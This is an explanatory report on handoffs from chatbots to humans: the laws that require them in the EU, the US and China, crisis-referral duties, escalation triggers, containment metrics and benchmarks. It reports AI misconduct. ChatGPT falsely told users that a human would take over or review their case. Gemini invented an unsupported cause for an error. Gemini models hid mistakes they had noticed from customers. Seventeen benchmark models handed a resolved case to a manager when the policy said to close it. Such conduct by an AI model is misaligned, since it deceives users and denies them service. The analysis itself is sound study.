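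Financial services are the exception. Under Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, a consumer buying a financial service at a distance has the right to reach a person on request if the company uses online tools such as a chatbot or an automated adviser. The right applies before the consumer signs the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information the consumer received before signing.

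This right applies even when there is no automated decision, unlike the right in Article 22. Someone confused by a bank's AI assistant's description of an investment can ask to speak to an employee before investing. However, if another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, as is the case for consumer credit, those rules apply instead.

A broader right could come through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on manipulative and unfair practices online. While preparing it, the European Commission considered whether customers dealing with a bot should be able to reach a person on request. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new right is probably years away.

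### New York City and Washington

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service, including chatbots and phone menus. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that businesses would have to give customers the option of talking to a person. The automated system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. The city called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

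The proposal goes further than California's law in some ways. It would regulate how well the chatbot performs as well as how customers get past it. If the chatbot can't fulfil a request, the business would have to connect the customer to a person quickly (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*).

A business that offered none of the specified routes to human help would be presumed to be acting deceptively and unconscionably unless it proved otherwise. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, it would also have to keep records, including the number of interactions resolved without a single-step transfer and the number involving customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. California's prosecutors will lack this sort of evidence.

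The proposal is open for public comment until December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), so its details may change.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. Human customer service agents would have to say at once where they are, and AI agents would have to say at once that they are AI. Both would have to transfer the customer to a US call centre on request. The bill is mainly meant to stop companies from moving jobs abroad, so it focuses more on where the call goes than on whether the customer gets help. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

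### What sets off the duty

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What sets off the duty | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Starts 1 January 2027 | The customer asks | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| California, AB 578 | In force | The automated system can't address the concern | Promptly |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Adaptation period ends in late December | The customer asks | Three minutes on average, for 95% of calls |
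| EU Consumer Rights Directive | In force | Nothing: contact details must always be available | Quickly and efficiently |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | In force | The customer asks | No fixed time |
| New York City rule | Proposed | The customer asks, or the chatbot can't fulfil the request | Quickly |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Not passed | The customer asks | No fixed time found in summaries |

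None of these laws clearly requires a system to offer a person before the customer asks. AB 578 and the New York proposal come closest, because the bot's failure to help can trigger the duty to provide one. The natural way to comply is for the bot to tell the customer it can't resolve the problem and offer a transfer. But a delivery platform could argue that a permanently visible "talk to a person" button is enough, because it lets the customer connect promptly.

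Waiting for the customer to ask works well enough for people who know that the bot has failed them and are confident enough to push, but badly for those who don't realise that a human could do more or who assume that the bot's refusal is final. A duty that starts with the bot's failure should protect the second group better, but only if the system can recognise the failure. New York's count of repeat contacts would help, because a customer who comes back within three days probably didn't get what they needed the first time.

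Even a right to reach a person on request wouldn't prevent some failures. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight to a funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. Moffatt had no reason to ask for a human when he booked, because the bot seemed to have answered his question. He got his money only because a Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline was responsible for the wrong answer.

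## What do bot-disclosure and companion-chatbot laws require?

The oldest chatbot laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a bot, since a customer who believes they are already talking to a person has no reason to ask for one. Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which states define differently but roughly as bots that can meet a user's social or emotional needs. These laws also require operators to direct suicidal users to help.

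### What disclosure does for a handoff

California's bot law has been in force since July 2019. It bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A business that clearly discloses the bot doesn't break the law. A support bot that calls itself Megan and explains a late delivery probably doesn't break it either, because it isn't selling anything.

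Maine's 2025 law requires a business that uses a chatbot in trade to tell consumers they aren't dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer could otherwise be misled, whether or not the business intends to mislead them. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it a year later. Most businesses there now have to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asks, but people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it at the start of high-risk exchanges. A separate Utah law requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before the user begins.

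Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required the company that develops an AI system to make sure people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

Disclosure helps most where people have a right to a human only if they ask for one, as under California's AB 1609. Utah's general rule doesn't suit such a right well, because customers have to suspect they are talking to a bot before the business must confirm it.

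Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the law covers ChatGPT, that requirement would arguably apply to a message falsely announcing a handoff to a human, like the one ChatGPT sent Zane Shamblin.

But disclosure doesn't tell users whether a human is available, or that they need one. It also does little for people who confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes research showing that people value these products for their constant availability and freedom from judgement, and that many already know they aren't talking to a person, so a reminder every three hours tells them nothing new.

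### Crisis duties in four states

Nearly a dozen states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and connect users to crisis resources. The count is from Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. Four of these laws show how the requirements vary.

| | New York, General Business Law Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
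|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Operators of AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship | Operators of platforms offering chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots |
| What sets off the duty | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including intent | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
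| What the operator must do | Have a protocol that includes a crisis referral | Have and publish a protocol that includes a crisis referral | Detect the crisis and interrupt the chat with a referral | Have and publish a protocol that includes a crisis referral |
| What it must report | Nothing to the state | Referral counts and protocols, yearly from July 2027 | An annual filing | Referral counts, on its website |
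| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Individuals | Individuals and the attorney general |

All four laws require a referral, but none requires the operator to make a warm transfer or check whether the user called anyone. If the user ignores the number and keeps typing, the chatbot can continue the conversation, provided it doesn't produce harmful content.

Under SB 243, an operator can't let a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a hotline or text line.

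*Companion Chatbots* (2026), by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, sets out what operators must include in their annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the past year and describe their protocols, without including any information that identifies users. The number doesn't show how many referrals they should have issued.

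The right to sue may matter more to companies than the reports do. In California, someone injured by a violation can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that Oregon also set damages at $1,000 per violation and warns companies about class actions. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

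### Which assistants count as companions?

These laws mostly don't cover customer service bots. California's SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. It also exempts simple voice-controlled speakers and video game characters that can't discuss mental health or stray from the game. So the law doesn't protect a suicidal passenger who writes to an airline's bot, and whether the bot gives an emergency number depends on the airline and the company that trained the model. Because the exemption covers only bots limited to these purposes, a bank might lose it by giving its assistant a warm personality and letting it chat about a customer's divorce.

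It is less clear whether these laws cover general assistants. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots because they use emotional language, can recall earlier chats, and have users who form intense attachments to them. California's definition supports this reading because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the company markets it.

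However, the same committee reads SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. A company with a single assistant could therefore argue that it is exempt even if the assistant meets the definition. OpenAI would find it hard to make that argument because ChatGPT also hosts a store of customised versions.

New York's definition is narrower. It covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that mostly waits for questions is more likely to fall outside it. When California's cable and broadband association opposed a later bill, it asked legislators to copy New York's definition.

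A user who mentions suicide while getting help with a spreadsheet needs a crisis referral as much as one who mentions it to a companion chatbot, so it would be odd for the duty to provide one to depend on the type of chatbot. Lawmakers had reasons to regulate companions separately, such as emotional dependence and sexual content, but a crisis referral is easy enough to provide that they could require it of any assistant that holds open-ended conversations.

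### Adam's Law and the choice it leaves to companies

California added a stricter law for under-18s in September 2026. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is looser. When the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must do at least one of two things:

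- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to a crisis line such as 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent at the time. If it later learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

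The second option is better than showing a phone number because the child can reach a counsellor in a tap or two. It falls short of a warm transfer because the law doesn't require the operator to pass on any context.

Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or a suitable adult. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking their help. A rule that only required chatbots to display a hotline number would not address this.

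The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California, including operators whose platform has only one chatbot. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children, so some adults may benefit too. The crisis duties start in July 2027. Independent auditors will check compliance, and public prosecutors can enforce the law. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue.

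### The bill that would have paused the chat

California also considered requiring chatbots to stop replying to users of any age after a "credible crisis expression". Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced the bill, AB 1988 (the PAUSE Act), in February 2026. The term means a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, that the user intends or wants to harm themselves or someone else. A keyword match alone would not trigger the requirement.

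The struck-out passages in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) show the bill's first version. After one such statement, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to contact a person, give them the details for 988 and warn that it might pause. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would stop replying for 20 minutes and display the crisis line's contact options.

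Pellerin rewrote the bill in April. Under the new version, a second crisis statement within 72 hours would pause the chatbot's replies until an employee or agent of the operator had reviewed the conversation. This moderator would choose a response under the operator's published policy, such as lifting the pause, suspending the account, or notifying the user's contacts or the authorities, and would document the reasons. The operator could not present the pause as a punishment or give the user an assessment of their risk.

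The rewrite added a human to the process, but it could also make the pause much longer. Instead of ending after twenty minutes, the pause would last until someone got to the case, and the bill set no deadline for that. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill but asked its author to consider a time limit. It also asked what training moderators would need and why the window was 72 hours.

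The bill also would not have required the moderator to speak to the user. Someone who wrote twice about suicide could have lost access to the chatbot and received a phone number, while a moderator they had never spoken to decided what to do about their account. The bill's findings cite crisis counselling research in which pauses reduced emotional intensity and impulsivity. But a counsellor is normally present during such a pause, so the research is weak support for leaving someone with a message on a screen.

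The warning would have told users exactly what would trigger the pause, so a user as guarded as Sophie Rottenberg was with her family and therapist might have avoided repeating the words.

AB 1988 died in the Senate privacy committee, according to *Legislative Update*, a July memo to the licensing board (Helms, 2026). Its first committee had approved it 14–0 and the Assembly had passed it, but the Senate committee's June hearings were cancelled three times at Pellerin's request. None of the state laws Hanson reviewed sets a point at which a chatbot must end the conversation.

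### China drops the human takeover

The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in a draft published on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* describes the draft as targeting systems that deliberately try to act like humans. When a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, the provider would have had to have a human take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. No American law described here requires anything similar.

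The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, don't contain the takeover. A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows what replaced it. Article 13 has two levels:

1. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help.
2. If a user is clearly in a situation that threatens life or health, such as an act of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene with assistance or other necessary measures and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

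The second level also applies when a user is facing or has already suffered a major financial loss. This trigger could help someone who is telling a companion chatbot about an ongoing scam. None of the four American laws in the table has a similar trigger.

A provider could still have an employee join the chat, but it can also meet the duty to intervene in other ways. The regulators kept the third-party alert and dropped the requirement that a person talk to the user. The original rule would have been expensive. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A service of that size would need a very large trained staff working around the clock, and an untrained employee who took over such a chat could make things worse.

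The alert can work in China because the rules also make providers collect the necessary details. Users must supply their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact when they register. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, by comparison, protects only adults who have set it up. But Chinese users have much less choice about whether someone hears of their crisis. Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy, but unlike Adam's Law, it has no express exception for a user whose guardian is the source of the danger.

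The rules don't apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants or education unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. Companies have read this exemption as covering their main products. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built and left their general assistants alone. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March. If regulators accept that reading, most conversations with these apps fall outside Article 13, even when someone mentions suicide.

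Fines under China's rules are low, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger life or health and lead to harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators' power to order a service to stop is a stronger threat. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, including how they identify and respond to users in extreme situations, so officials can ask about the crisis process before anyone is hurt.

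### Detecting what users don't say outright

All these duties depend on detecting the crisis. Several states, including California, require "evidence-based" methods for this, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. Connecticut's new law instead refers to clinical best practices and expertise for a chatbot's response to a user in crisis. Hanson argues that operators can't tell what would satisfy such standards. She knows of no highly accurate, validated method for predicting suicidal intent that works at scale outside clinical settings.

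Language models respond fairly well when a user states an intention plainly, but inconsistently when the user states it indirectly. Hanson describes a test in which someone told a chatbot that they had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

This weakens the laws, and the reports they require could hide the weakness. An operator whose detector misses most indirect statements will issue fewer referrals, and its low count may look like evidence that few of its users are in crisis. An operator with a sensitive detector will look worse because it reports more referrals.

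Detecting a crisis that the user hasn't stated requires more surveillance, because the system has to infer their mental state from context and perhaps from earlier conversations. Hanson notes that Washington's health privacy law and Connecticut's data privacy law restrict the use of inferred health data. Developers also need realistic examples to train a detector, but stripping out identifying details can remove the context that makes an indirect statement recognisable. Hanson suggests human review of the cases that models may miss, and clearer legal protection for operators that try to balance safety against privacy.

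Liability may also push companies towards generic hotline messages. A missed referral could bring a lawsuit, while a needless one costs the company almost nothing, and a fixed message is simple to log and to defend in court. A cautious legal department might therefore have the chatbot show the 988 number at every mention of death, including to a widow writing a eulogy. The operator would have complied with the law, but users would learn to ignore the message.

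I expect this effect to be strongest for laws that measure compliance by whether a referral was made, though no evidence here shows how much it has changed companies' behaviour.

 

Ordinary lawsuits, by contrast, give companies a reason to care about the whole conversation, because providing a hotline number doesn't excuse a company whose chatbot then talks the user out of calling it. In its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family is suing over everything else the chatbot allegedly told him.

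## How do customer service systems decide when to transfer?

The companion chatbot laws mostly exempt customer service bots, and the laws on reaching a person rarely specify when a bot should offer a transfer. Operators therefore choose most of the triggers themselves, and six are common.

| Trigger | How a system detects it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | A menu button, keywords or a language model's reading of the message | The bot treats the request as one more question to answer |
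| The bot keeps failing | A count of failed answers, clarifying questions or repeated actions | The customer changes the subject and the count restarts |
| Anger or distress | A classifier that scores the customer's messages | It reacts when the customer is already furious |
| Low confidence | The model's estimate of its own accuracy | The estimate is wrong |
| The request exceeds the bot's authority | Written policy, and limits on what the bot's tools can do | The bot offers a manager in a case it could have closed |
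| A listed topic, such as fraud or bereavement | Keywords or a classifier, followed by a fixed rule | The customer never uses the expected words |

### Requests, failures and fixed rules

An explicit request for a human is the easiest trigger to detect. Simple bots follow a decision tree or match keywords to preset replies, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a customer has to use the word the designer chose. A language model can understand "is there anyone real I can talk to", so what happens next depends mainly on how the operator wants the bot to handle the request.

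To detect repeated failure, the system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps running counts of clarifying questions and requests for a human. Signals in the conversation can prompt it to consider a handoff, but it decides by applying fixed rules that use those counts, so a single keyword isn't enough. The counts reset when the customer changes the subject. This prevents an old failure from triggering a transfer over a new question, but the system may treat a customer who has failed at three things in a row as a new case each time.

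Designers disagree about whether failure should trigger a transfer. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) reproduces a set of agent instructions that forbid a transfer when a tool call fails. The agent must correct the details and try again, and may transfer only if the user explicitly asks. This is sensible for a mistyped order number, but as a general rule it leaves customers who don't know they can ask for a person stuck with a bot that keeps retrying. Xu instead suggests a limit, such as transferring after three identical tool calls.

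For listed topics, some engineers don't let the language model decide. Tech With RJ (2026), in *How to Build an AI Support Agent*, describes an agent that sorted support tickets for HackerRank, Claude and Visa in a hackathon. Ordinary code chooses between escalating, declining and drafting an answer before the model writes anything. The engineer gives three reasons:

- A ticket can contain text that talks a model into treating fraud as a routine question.
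- A model update can change where tickets go even though nobody has touched the code.
- A model that both decides and answers leans towards answering.

The article's example is a stolen card, where a confident reply with an outdated phone number delays the customer when minutes matter. The agent finished 9th of 1,349 entries in a hackathon, which is a much easier test than a bank's real queue. Fixed code still depends on whatever reads the ticket to recognize that "there's a payment in Lisbon I didn't make" is about fraud.

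### How sure is the bot?

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as weighing the cost of a wrong action against the cost of an employee's time. If a mistaken refund costs $50 and a review costs $5, the AI agent should hand the case to an employee whenever it estimates more than a one-in-ten chance that it is wrong.

The calculation is reliable only if the model estimates its own accuracy well. In the study, overconfident models acted when they should have handed over, and underconfident models transferred cases they could have handled. The direction of the error varied by model and subject, so an operator that switches models may need a new handoff threshold even if its policy and costs stay the same.

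Customer service systems can make handoff decisions accurately in a narrow field. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a triage agent for a regulated business whose handoff precision and recall both exceeded 90%. That means more than 90% of the handoffs it made were needed, and it made more than 90% of the needed handoffs. The paper's automated evaluation agreed with human raters 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

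### Anger is a late signal

In August 2024, Alibaba tested human takeovers on its Taobao marketplace in a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Of these workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard queries, and took over when an algorithm flagged a problem or when they saw fit. The others handled every chat themselves. The table compares the AI agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that a human handled from the start.

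| What led to the takeover | Share of the AI's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm found the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
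| No takeover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Takeovers for technical reasons worked well, though slowly. Takeovers for customer frustration tended to come late in the chat and went badly. The workers also made less effort in them. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to look for information or suggest solutions, although they showed as much empathy as in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers believed they couldn't win these customers back. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba seems to have paid workers for these chats by volume, without the quality bonus it paid for their other chats.

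The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by late takeovers. Workers were randomly assigned the AI agent, but customers' anger wasn't random. The researchers therefore compared angry customers with customers who had similar recorded characteristics but mostly hadn't become angry. Some of the gap between these groups would exist whether an AI or a human had answered first. Even so, an operator would be unwise to use anger as its main trigger for a transfer, because a customer who stays polite through six useless answers needs a person as much as one who starts swearing after two.

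### What the employee should receive

In a good transfer, the employee learns why the customer is there, what they want and what the bot has already tried. The customer learns that a person is coming, why, and roughly how long the wait will be. Xu's design provides most of what the employee needs, including the original request and what triggered the handoff. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the chat history and details such as the latest topic and the customer's last phrases, and the operator can add a private note for the employee.

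The employee who takes over the disputed card charge might start from a note that the customer has passed the identity check and doesn't recognise a $64 payment from 3 November, that the merchant hasn't replied, and that the bot has no authority to refund her.

The summary has to be short because employees are busy. The Alibaba workers had about three chats open at once, so few of them could have read a long transcript before replying. The transcript should still be available, since a model can leave out a crucial detail.

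Completed identity checks should carry over too. A reader of consumer advocate Christopher Elliott's column complained that employees asked again for his name, address and member number, even though the log showed he had verified them earlier that day.

### What a high containment rate hides

Many operators judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching an employee. This rate is easy to measure and closely tracks labour costs, but a customer who gives up counts the same as one who was helped.

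Suppose 1,000 people contact a company and 800 never reach an employee, so the containment rate is 80%. The bot may have helped 600 of those 800, while the other 200 gave up. If the company then hides the button for reaching a person and another 100 customers give up, the rate rises to 90%, although the bot has solved no more problems than before.

Pricing can reinforce the mistake of assuming that a customer who leaves was helped. Intercom, which sells a customer service bot called Fin, has charged $0.99 for each case the bot resolves. It has counted a case as resolved when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Some of those customers are satisfied, but others have just given up.

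In the summer of 2026, hackers took $125 from Amy Pollick's PayPal account. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes her attempt to get help from the company's AI assistant. It told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times, and nobody joined the chat. She wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. After two weeks, Elliott contacted the company himself, and it called her, apologised and returned the money.

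PayPal's assistant correctly recognised that Pollick needed a human, but the transfer failed. Because no employee entered the chat, it still counted as contained by the usual definition. A count of transfer offers would look even better, since the assistant made four to this one customer. To find the fault, PayPal would have had to compare how many customers accepted an offer with how many reached someone.

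PayPal's assistant told Pollick that it was "still in beta testing". *How not to use generative AI* (2024) describes a case two years earlier in which it used the same words. It opened that chat by saying that a payment of $23.64 had been declined. The customer could find no such payment, and the assistant offered only a generic link, so the customer phoned an employee. If PayPal measured containment for the chat alone, it would have counted this chat as a success even though it led to a phone call.

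In the Alibaba experiment, the chats that the AI agent finished alone were much shorter and led to no more repeat contacts than usual, so the agent probably solved customers' problems about as often as a person would have. But ratings for these chats fell almost as much as in the chats that workers took over because of frustration. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication was the cause. An operator that tracked only speed and how many chats the agent finished alone would have missed this drop. Ratings are also incomplete, because customers rated only 17% of chats in the experiment.

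### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The company said the assistant's work was equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents and reported a 25% fall in repeat enquiries. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

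Chum (2026) reports in the Polish trade article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. The title translates as "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but Klarna's number was an estimate of the assistant's workload.

Klarna's early figures were more informative than a containment rate alone because they included repeat enquiries. They could still hide poor results on hard cases, since an average over millions of chats mostly reflects simple questions about payments and refunds. An operator needs separate figures for disputes, fraud and anything else its bot handles rarely or badly.

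In mid-2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs.

### Testing the decision to transfer

Several benchmarks for service agents include transfers to a human. The most widely used is τ-bench, in which an AI agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a phone company while following a written policy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that even the revised English original contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one right outcome, and that it gives some models inflated scores.

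Defining a handoff is surprisingly hard. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the agent's last reply contains one. A live transfer, a ticket for a human specialist or a message that someone will be in touch counts, but a phone number or general support page doesn't. The program then compares the result with whether the conversation warranted a handoff, so it can catch both missed and needless ones. However, the check uses only the agent's words, so the false promise of a human review that ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks would probably count.

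Other tests check what the agent did. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents partly by comparing the company's database at the end of a call with the correct final version. This catches an agent that transfers a caller instead of rebooking their flight. But it doesn't catch an agent that correctly refuses a request and then transfers the caller needlessly, if the transfer leaves the database unchanged.

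*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate grade for how each conversation ends. Twenty language models acted as support agents in 132 cases with written policies, while another model played the customer. Each case ran three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight personas, which changed the customer's behaviour but not the facts. The agents had to act through tools, so promising a manager did not count unless the agent notified one.

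Most of the models correctly identified what the policy required. For the 14 models whose transcripts Deng and colleagues compared in detail, the personas mainly affected how the conversation ended and barely affected how often the agent made the wrong decision.

One persona, the customer who "wants the reason", asks for the rule behind an outcome even when the outcome is favourable. In 41 test cases, the agent should approve the request, and the policy allows it to offer a manager only after a refusal. In these cases, 31.2% of conversations with this customer (179 of 574) ended in a handoff to a manager, compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer. The grader marked 152 of the 179 as wrong endings. It records only one type of failure per conversation, so the other 27 had presumably failed an earlier check.

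The customer who "gives up early" caused the opposite failure, a missed handoff. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to refuse, take a callback number and notify a manager. This customer said "never mind" after the refusal and left before the agent had passed on the case, so completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. A company that judged its bot by containment would count these missed handoffs as successes.

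These rates don't measure how often real bots transfer people needlessly, because Deng and colleagues deliberately kept cases and personas that could change the result, and a language model played every customer.

### The customer who asked why

In one of the 41 cases, a customer called Crystal reports that her free-returns service was mistakenly removed from her plan. Under the policy, the agent must open her account, record how she found out and use a tool to check whether the removal was an error. If it was, it must restore the service and close the case. The tool confirms the error, and all 20 models restore the service. With a neutral customer, who thanks the agent and leaves, 19 of the 20 complete the case in all three runs.

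When Crystal wants the reason for the mistake, she asks which rule caused it or how the agent knows it was a mistake. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 told her that it couldn't see the cause. When she asked what "in error" meant, Claude repeated that it had only a confirmation and offered to pass the case to a manager, and she accepted. Seventeen models notified a manager, although the policy required them to close the case.

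The other three models answered her and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash told her that an unexpected system error, not a policy rule, was to blame. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a similar answer but added that the error happened during an update, which nothing in the records supported. Muse Glimmer 30B said the removal was a mistake that had now been corrected, and that no rule applied.

Deng and colleagues reject the view that the 17 handoffs were reasonable caution, because the policy was clear and, in their view, the other two models answered without going beyond the records. The argument for caution is that an agent that won't go beyond its records has little to offer a customer who keeps asking, and one that tries harder may make something up, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when it invented an update.

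Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores are too high. Its answer blamed a system fault, but the tool's output showed only that the removal was an error, which could equally have been an employee's mistake. A second automated judge, which scored how well each agent met the customer's needs, gave that answer full marks. It couldn't see the tool's results, so it couldn't tell a supported explanation from a plausible guess. Muse Glimmer 30B stayed closer to the facts, though it was one of the weakest models in the customer service test overall.

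I think most of the 17 handoffs were still mistakes, though mild ones. Crystal had her service back and hadn't asked for a person. Claude was right to admit that it didn't know the cause, but it could have stopped after saying that the record contained no further detail. Whether a manager would help depends on whether managers can see more than the bot can, and the operator could tell the bot whether they can. If they can't, Crystal waits for an email that repeats what she already knows.

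### When the customer demands a supervisor

A customer who insists on a human is in a different position from Crystal. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from an updated version of τ-bench. A passenger wants compensation for a flight that has already landed, which the policy forbids. When the agent refuses, the passenger asks whether it is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor. The agent reasons that further argument won't help and transfers them, which the paper describes as surrender.

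The passenger plainly asked for a person, so the bot should make the transfer, even though the supervisor probably can't pay the compensation either and the handoff may achieve nothing. Under California's AB 1609, a large airline that trained its bot to resist such requests could soon be breaking the law. Sometimes, too, the customer is right and the bot's records are wrong, and a person may be the only one who can find that out. Before transferring the passenger, the bot should explain the refusal and warn that a supervisor is unlikely to change it.

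Better explanations might prevent many of these demands. Wu and colleagues gave simulated customers a mistaken idea about how to solve their problem and found that, in their private reasoning, the agents usually noticed the mistake. But three Gemini models failed to tell the customer in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had noticed it. In a harder version, the customer kept insisting until the agent explained why the idea wouldn't work, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on airline tasks fell by 53.3% from its normal level. With instructions to expect insistence and defend its reasoning, its score fell by only 15.6%. These scores cover the whole task, not just transfers.

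Anger alone seems to matter less than this example suggests. In PersonaChatBench, completion fell by only half a percentage point on average when the customer became frustrated after a refusal, but by 7.5 points when the customer was politely curious. An operator that wants fewer needless handoffs should therefore work on how its bot responds when customers ask why. To reduce missed handoffs, it could have the bot offer the manager in the same message as the refusal, before the customer can leave.

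## How do crisis lines escalate, and what have AI companies built?

A customer service bot has to decide when to bring in a person, but at a crisis line a person has already answered, so the decision is whether to involve anyone else, such as a relative, a mobile team or the police. Crisis lines have written standards for this decision, and AI companies can measure their own products against them.

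### What a crisis counsellor does

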